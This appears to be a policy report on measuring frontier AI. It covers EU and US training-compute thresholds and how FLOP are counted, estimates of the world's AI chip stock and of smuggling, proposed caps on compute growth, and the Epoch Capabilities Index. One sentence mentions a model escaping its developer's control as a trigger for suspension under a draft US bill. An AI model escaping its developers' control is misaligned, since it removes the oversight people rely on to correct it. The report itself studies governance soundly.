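Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites the same figure from RTR, the Austrian regulator. Meta's model used almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP but well under the American thresholds. To stay below the European threshold with the same number of parameters, Meta would have had to limit training to about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the number it used.

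The formula needs both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, because a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Of the unnamed models in the Commission's examples, one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while another with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model was trained on eleven times as much text.

The other method uses hardware data. A developer multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s take about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 234 days to reach 10^26. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the first run would cost about $11 million and the second about $112 million. The hardware method matters for verification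 because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing what the customer trained.

Providers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could be over the threshold. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals little more than two months of growth, so it affects when a company's models first cross the threshold more than whether they eventually do.

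### What counts towards the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which leaves room for argument about when training begins and ends. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (training examples written by another AI system), unless that data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation behind all 100, because it had to generate them all to find the best ten.

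Providers need not count several large uses of compute, including safety testing, failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something. They may also leave out reward models, the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The most important exclusion is that when a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation, the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total.

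Suppose a company uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of private training text. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including the trillion it generated, which uses another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The reported total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the European threshold, although some of the new model's ability comes from the larger model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

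The exclusion is practical, because a company that buys access to somebody else's model may not know how much compute was used to train it. As a result, the total covers only the compute a developer used on its own model, which can be far less than the compute used to train the other models it draws on.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting even less compute, only that used in pretraining, for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, post-training adds little to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that repeated measurement is impractical. In the cases they knew of, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% for a model of this kind.

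The argument that post-training uses too little compute to count is weaker now, because reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training since 2024. Excluding it would now give developers a reason to move work into the uncounted stage. Even when post-training's share of compute was small, that share understated its effect on capability. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The Commission's broader definition is harder to apply but closer to what a regulator wants to know.

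The same problem arises when one company modifies another's model. The modifier takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use more compute than the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold to improve the model and still not count as its provider.

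### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators need an inexpensive way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that training compute does this better than any other available measure, though they do not claim that it measures danger.

Training compute is linked to danger through several steps. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its error in predicting text. Lower error tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability makes misuse more harmful and leads more people to rely on the model, which makes its failures more harmful too. Each step is a correlation that loses some information, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

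They argue that compute thresholds have practical advantages despite this weakness. The compute figure is available before training starts, and outsiders can check it against hardware records. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Evading the threshold by using less compute is unattractive because, with a given method, it produces a weaker model.

Under the proposed system, models above the threshold are tested for dangerous abilities, and whether they are restricted depends on the results. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends this system, arguing that if regulators relied on capability tests alone, every developer would have to test every model, including thousands with no realistic prospect of helping anyone build a bioweapon. Many startups, unlike large laboratories, could not afford this testing.

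This argument is strongest for abilities that no model has yet shown. If the next dangerous ability is likely to appear first in an unusually large training run, regulators can find it by watching a few companies. Transformer's 2024 defence noted that the leading language models had, up to then, consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. The case for the filter depends on that pattern continuing.

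### Two objections

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. They reply that she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which can be imperfect filters if a better test follows, and that governments can revise the number as the technology changes.

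The reply answers her first point better than her second, because someone has to make the revisions, and the European experience is discouraging. The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, and that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed the review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens more models to pass the threshold within months. In October 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

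Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objects that compute thresholds give AI companies another reason to use less compute. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he compares the thresholds with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank holds more capital. Those rules have their own problems, but banks generally want to grow, whereas AI companies try to reduce compute even without regulation because it is a cost.

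Heim and Koessler regard better efficiency as ordinary progress, not evasion. That is fair to the companies, but either way the regulator faces a capable model below the threshold. Ball's evidence for how fast efficiency is improving is weaker than his argument. He cites an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one eighteenth as many parameters. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the ratio is an estimate, and a model with fewer parameters can make up much of the difference in compute by training on more text.

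Ball then presents a dilemma. If governments keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, the rules cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, much of the industry comes under rules meant for a few firms as computing gets cheaper.

The second half of the dilemma is now in dispute in Washington. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this would eventually cover startups far from the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold. It gives no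 source for that figure, but Sacks's general complaint is reasonable, since many companies can afford an $11 million training run.

Transformer only partly addresses Ball's dilemma. Its two-stage filter is meant to catch dangerous abilities when they first emerge, but it explicitly leaves open whether the threshold should later rise to keep up with the frontier or fall to cover smaller models as they gain those abilities. European law leans towards raising it, because the law defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this is not a fixed level of capability. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus does not become safer when a more capable model is released.

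### How better algorithms move the line

The speed at which methods improve decides how serious this problem is. Suppose a capability needs C FLOP today and training methods become g times more efficient each year. After t years, the same capability needs

C / g^t.

For a capability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, this gives the following figures.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
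|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |

With a threefold gain, the compute needed for the capability is still just above the European threshold after two years, but with a sixfold gain it is far below. A developer who reproduces the capability even a few months later can already do so with less than the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

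Published estimates cover most of this range. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to annual gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. None of these figures measures how fast the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability falls, which may be faster or slower than the average for predicting text.

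Regulators could account for more efficient methods by setting thresholds in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Models with equal effective compute should be roughly equally capable. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is a better proxy for risk than raw training compute, but consider it much harder to measure.

Uncertainty in g, the yearly gain from better training methods, makes a threshold on effective compute harder to apply. Suppose a model is trained with 10^25 FLOP two years after the base year. If the yearly gain is threefold, its effective compute is 9 × 10^25, which is under a threshold of 10^26. If the gain is sixfold, its effective compute is 3.6 × 10^26, which is over. The model and the training run are the same in both cases, so the model's legal status would depend on a number that researchers cannot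 yet estimate precisely. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so the regulated firm would hold most of the evidence about its own g. Measuring a model's error on unseen text avoids the need to estimate g, because better methods lower the error directly, but it requires a trained model.

A fixed threshold can still be useful despite this erosion. In the threefold case, about two years pass between the first model with a dangerous ability and the time when others can reach it below the European line. If regulators use those years to find out what the first models can do, rather than only collect notifications, they will know which tests to run on smaller ones, and the Commission can designate a small model that fails them.

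### Capability that the total misses

The calculation above assumes that, among models built with methods of the same age, more training compute means a more capable model. Epoch AI found an exception in 2025, when it concluded that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model that summer, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which the company had released earlier that year. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. A threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

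This is an estimate, since OpenAI did not publish the totals, and one pair of models does not overturn the broader correlation. But the pair weakens Transformer's claim that the leading models have consistently been trained with the most compute, and exceptions at the frontier are the most serious kind for a filter meant to catch new dangers.

Reasoning at run time further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot, even though the model's training compute is the same.

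Transformer suggests that laws could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning and at run time, or could cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. Counting reinforcement learning is straightforward, and the European guidelines' general rule already leans toward this. Run-time compute is harder to count because it varies between users and the developer does not know it in advance. A clause about equivalent performance would cover the right models, but applying it would require testing them, and the main advantage of a compute threshold is that it works before such tests are possible.

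### What crossing the line can justify

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can do completely different things. The European guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess, which is not a general-purpose model even though it exceeds the 10^23 FLOP that usually indicates one. Hyperdimensional notes that Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models based on DNA or RNA, a thousand times lower than the threshold for general models. In both cases, officials had to know a model's purpose before they could interpret its compute total.

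Compute thresholds are best suited to duties that place little burden on developers and are easy to lift. A law can reasonably require a developer that crosses the threshold to notify a regulator, test for dangerous abilities and protect the model's weights against theft. Heim and Koessler would also allow precautionary safeguards, as long as the developer can drop them if tests find no danger.

A limit on training compute would have more serious side effects. If developers agreed to cap training at 10^26 FLOP per model, effective compute would still rise ninefold in two years if efficiency tripled each year, and 36-fold if efficiency rose sixfold each year. The limit would also steer the industry's best researchers towards these efficiency improvements, which it doesn't cover.

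Even a well-chosen compute threshold can miss a model that its developer uses only internally. The European duties apply to models that providers place on the market, which can include internal use that is essential to a service for others. Huijts notes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. The revoked American order applied to planned training whether or not a release followed, and in that respect it was better suited to a takeoff in which laboratories first use their strongest models for their own research.

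Anthropic's draft bill uses training compute to determine which models count as frontier systems, but sets a separate test for suspending them. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, suspending a model would require a federal judge and an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. A FLOP count couldn't show whether a model had met that standard, which may be too high because it leaves little time to act once the threat is imminent.

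## Counting chips and capping the growth of computing power

A training compute threshold for individual models doesn't limit a company's total computing power. A company can keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP and still have a million chips, which it can use to train many models or run many copies of one. Counting chips measures this capacity. The count becomes more important once AI systems can do research, because the same chips can then run both the experiments and the AI systems doing the research.

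### From sales figures to a world total

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so researchers infer the number from other records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database has estimates for five large chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes quarterly AI chip revenue, splits it between chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices to get the number sold. As a rough check, it also tracks the memory, packaging and silicon that the chips consume, because the supply of these limits how many chips can be made.

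Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power it shipped doubled.

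In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A later estimate of smuggling implies that the stock had reached roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

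Most of these estimates have a 90% confidence interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size equals about five months of growth. The estimates are accurate enough to show whether the world is adding chips much faster than before, especially since an error that is the same percentage every year doesn't affect the growth rate. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable because it has disclosed shipments of its main chips, while those for Amazon are the least reliable.

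Electricity use provides another way to estimate the number of chips in a data centre. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers and cooling also need power. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so a site that draws 1.1 gigawatts could hold about 790,000 of them. Amazon built a site of that size for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The method is less reliable than this agreement suggests, because newer chips do more work per watt and an analyst has to know which ones are inside. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that the mix of chips added each year matches the mix Nvidia sold that year. Satellite images can reveal a new site and the size of its cooling equipment, which gives a rough idea of its power, but they don't show the chips.

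Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Customs and production records suggest that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* therefore estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, whoever owns it.

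### What a given number of chips can do

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 H100s, about what Colossus 1 held in September 2024. At 40% of their peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, they could complete in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) a training run of

100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26.

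When the run ends, the same chips can run copies of the new model. At two operations per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 8 × 10^11 for each token. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so 10% of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. If each agent (a copy of the model working on its own task) writes 50 tokens a second, the chips can run

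100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.1 / [(8 × 10^11) × 50] ≈ 250,000 agents at once.

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while an employee works about 40, so these agents would work as many hours as a million people. The same assumptions give the following figures for larger stocks.

| H100-equivalents | Example | Training run in 100 days | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 250,000 |
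| 700,000 | New Carlisle | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.7 million |
| 15 million | World total published in January 2026 | 5.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 37 million |

The last row is a ceiling, since nobody could use all the world's chips for one purpose.

The training figures are fairly certain, because the main uncertainty is utilisation, which is usually between 30% and 50%. The number of agents is much less certain. With a trillion-parameter model, 5% utilisation and 100 tokens a second per agent, the first laboratory could run only 25,000 agents. With a 100-billion-parameter model, 30% utilisation and 20 tokens a second per agent, it could run more than seven million.

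H100-equivalents are also a poor unit for counting agents, because running agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for both. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If both rates continued for two years, computing power would grow sevenfold and the capacity to run agents 21-fold, so a government that tracked only computing power would badly underestimate the growth in agent capacity.

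The number of agents matters because AI research has so far been limited by the supply of skilled people as well as chips. A laboratory that buys ten times as many chips can't hire ten times as many good researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If agents could do the same work, even the 100,000 chips in the example could run more agents than there are people in the field.

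Agents that need constant correction are not equivalent to researchers. No laboratory could devote all its chips to agents either, because experiments also need chips. But automating research would take far fewer agents than automating the whole economy, which is another reason the point of no return could come before broad automation.

A limit on training runs would leave a laboratory free to use all its chips for research agents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that once AI can do a large part of AI development, governments have to control both the training and the running of models, which requires more invasive measures.

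### A cap on growth

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cleo Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposed a worldwide cap on the growth of the largest training runs, which would be held below 0.2 OOMs a year until 2050. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs is a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58. At that rate, the largest runs would double in size every 18 months and grow a hundredfold in a decade.

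Nardo's model was the goal of limiting global warming to 2°C, which gave governments a common aim even when they disagreed about how to reach it. The proposal therefore came without a policy for enforcing it, and Nardo left the official justification open too. (Nardo did argue that faster growth would bring little benefit, because an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to something like ChatGPT.) The limit for each year is

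10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)) FLOP.

The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 2026, which is below the European threshold. It would have delayed GPT-4, which Nardo put at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, until 2029, and would delay Grok 4 until 2035.

Nardo believed that training runs were growing about threefold a year, or 0.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over five years, the cap allows tenfold growth, while growth of fivefold a year would be about 3,000-fold.

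The proposal is vague about what it would count, so two governments could endorse the same target but disagree about whether training compute may grow. This matters more than the choice of 0.2. Nardo suggested counting a "footprint", which is effective compute including that of any earlier model the new one builds on. If algorithms improve threefold a year, limiting the footprint's growth to a factor of 1.58 a year requires actual training compute to fall by almost half every year. If the limit applies to actual compute instead, the footprint can still grow almost fivefold a year.

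Several commenters worried about a compute overhang, a stock of chips that could support much larger training runs than the rules allow, because anyone who broke the rules could then jump far ahead. One commenter thought the cap on training runs should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and another replied that it already did. But the stock of AI chips grows faster than Moore's law because buyers also spend more each year. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year while the largest permitted run grows 1.58 times, the ratio of possible to permitted run size grows about tenfold in five years. Someone else replied that restraining cheats might still be easier than making AI safe in a hurry. That may be true, but the overhang is a good reason to cap the supply of chips as well as the size of training runs.

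The starting date was also disputed. Nardo counted from 1 January 2022 because a limit starting on the day of negotiations would reward anyone who delayed them. A critic replied that every developer without a GPT-4 of its own would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo cited the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which let existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The critic answered that those countries could threaten the others, whereas OpenAI could not. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, and Grok 4 has made it worse, since the formula would now freeze the frontier for almost nine years.

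Other commenters questioned whether a steady rise made sense. One preferred a complete halt until researchers understood AI better, noting that climate targets do not permit a fixed amount of warming each decade. Another proposed limiting yearly improvement on a basket of leading benchmarks, which would also account for better algorithms. Someone replied that this resembled the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, and suggested limiting compute directly and using the benchmarks to adjust the limit. The commenter who proposed the basket later realized that developers might respond by moving into areas it didn't cover.

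### Registering chips

Scher and colleagues want to stop training runs from growing. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to developing superintelligence. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the level of Nardo's limit in 2022. It also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

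To enforce these limits, the treaty requires owners to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that a joint technical body would monitor the few factories that make AI chips, approve sales and transfers, and oversee the destruction of old chips. The body would also check that the chips in each facility were not doing prohibited work, and any facility it could not check would have to shut down.

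At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could practically use one small unregistered cluster to break the main limit. But the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in only six months, which makes the limit on further training of existing models easier to evade.

Better algorithms would also undermine the cluster limit. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limit has to fall just as fast, from 16 chips to about five after one year and to a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by the fourth year inspectors would have to monitor some home computers too. To avoid this, the treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, which is harder to monitor than chips.

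The draft covers old chips as well as new ones. New chips will soon outnumber those in use today, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The arithmetic supports this, since about 290 H100s running for 100 days are enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP. An estimate of the world's stock that may be wrong by millions of chips can't be used to detect 290, so a limit this low requires a register of individual chips.

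The United States already applies a cruder cap to exports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes licences for selling China certain chips just below the American frontier. Applicants must certify that total shipments to China will not exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. Checking compliance requires only sales figures, but the cap doesn't limit growth in either country. If American purchases grow 2.5 times in a year, the Chinese allowance grows by the same factor.

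### What a count can miss

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock but about a third of China's. This uncertainty hardly matters for tracking world growth, but it matters a great deal for an agreement between rivals, because 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place could complete a training run more than four times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days.

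Epoch AI reached the figure by combining two methods. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells. The central estimates are 530,000 and 700,000. Both depend on a guess about what investigators missed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The assumed detection rate of about 25% is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave an even wider range for 2024 alone, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

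Comparing records can expose some of the missing chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. This gap doesn't prove that the remaining chips went to China. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to trace restricted chips to universities and research institutions, but accounted for only 56 this way.

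Large undeclared sites would be harder to hide than smuggled chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, so a power company or someone studying satellite images would probably notice it. A site with 290 H100s needs only about 400 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government sites probably don't exist yet, but they expect the incentive to build them to grow.

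Even a complete count would not show how the chips are used. Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers, and products such as search and advertising. If a laboratory moved half its chips from serving customers to running research agents, its research could go much faster without any change in the figures for chip sales, chip ownership or power use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without a "know your customer" scheme, which requires suppliers to identify their users. MIRI's draft would let inspectors restrict the connections between chips to prevent large training runs, but research agents can run on much smaller groups of chips.

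### Official statistics

Governments know less than these private estimates might suggest. In 2023, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that no country had enough data on its own AI computing capacity. The OECD has since tried to fill part of the gap. In *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2025) counted cloud regions, the places where large providers keep computers for rent, and recorded which had AI chips. The pilot covered nine providers and found that 13 OECD countries had computing suitable for training AI models, according to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*.

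This method suits a government that wants to know whether its companies can rent AI chips at home. It is much less useful for tracking a takeoff, because counting regions does not show how many chips each one contains. It also leaves out data centres that companies build for their own use, where much of the frontier work happens.

The US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' computing capacity. It warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems, and it left China out of its chart of planned expansion for lack of information. It also publishes figures for AI-related imports, but customs records give the value of equipment that crosses a border, not who uses it afterwards.

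The United States could improve its statistics without a large new agency. Five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, so quarterly reports from them on their chips, locations and main uses would replace much of the present guesswork. The reports would still provide little information about China, where a rival would most want reliable figures.

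## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a gauge of general progress

Measuring what a developer's models can do requires testing them, since chip counts only show how much computing power the developer has. According to Epoch AI, a typical benchmark becomes too easy for the best models within one to three years. Old and new models have therefore rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, and no single benchmark shows a long-term trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model.

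### Joining tests that few models share

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point. On a steep benchmark, a small improvement takes a model from failing most questions to answering most of them correctly.

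C, D and α can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that predict scores closest to the real ones. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who took different tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but the models had enough benchmarks in common to link them.

Two models that share no test can be compared through a third. In a table that Epoch AI published for three mathematics benchmarks, Meta's Llama 2-70B, from 2023, has a score of 70% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-5, from 2025, has a score of 87% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Neither has a score on the other's test, but GPT-4o mini took both and got 91% and 7%. Turning the formula around gives

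ln[score / (1 − score)] = α(C − D).

Subtracting this equation for one model from the same equation for another removes the benchmark's difficulty and leaves the gap in capability. With slopes of 0.16 for GSM8K and 0.19 for the OTIS test, the two gaps are

GPT-4o mini − Llama 2-70B = (2.31 − 0.85) / 0.16 ≈ 9 points

GPT-5 − GPT-4o mini = (1.90 + 2.59) / 0.19 ≈ 24 points

so GPT-5 is about 33 points ahead of Llama 2-70B. Epoch AI's own scores for the two, 150.0 and 116.8, differ by the same amount. The match doesn't prove that the method works, because these slopes are rough values that suit Epoch AI's scores. The real procedure estimates slopes, difficulties and capabilities together from all the data.

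The method is fragile when a model scores near 0% or 100% on a test. If GPT-4o mini had scored 4% on the OTIS test instead of 7%, the second gap in the example would have been 27 points. Near the middle of the scale, a difference of three percentage points moves the estimate by less than one point. A model with a score near either extreme is a poor bridge, so the index needs many bridges, and Epoch AI gives no score to a model with fewer than four benchmark results.

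### What a point means

The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to choose two values to fix the scale. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between two models released less than 14 months apart.

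Only differences between index scores are meaningful, not ratios. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that doesn't make it 15% more capable, just as the year 2000 is not twice as late as the year 1000. On a benchmark as steep as the OTIS test, a gain of ten index points raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 87%. When the index was new, a gain of five points also corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

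A model's score can change even when the model doesn't, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 140.6 in an early table and 144.4 in Epoch AI's 2026 table, though part of the difference may be because the newer table gives one score per model instead of one per setting. Any rule based on a fixed number of points would therefore need to specify the edition of the index.

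### The trend and its break

These are some of the models that set records, with Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
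| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts OpenAI's newest model at 167. Globaia, a website that republishes the index, lists 174 for the frontier, but it also lists 122 for GPT-4, so it may be using a different edition. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, but each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the index doesn't establish which model is better.

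Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. The trend does not depend on a few benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, the average yearly growth since 2023 stayed within about a fifth of their main estimate.

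The most likely cause of the break in the overall trend is the arrival of reasoning models such as o1. Epoch AI finds that the top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. The break comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, but there are too few record-setting models to date it to the month.

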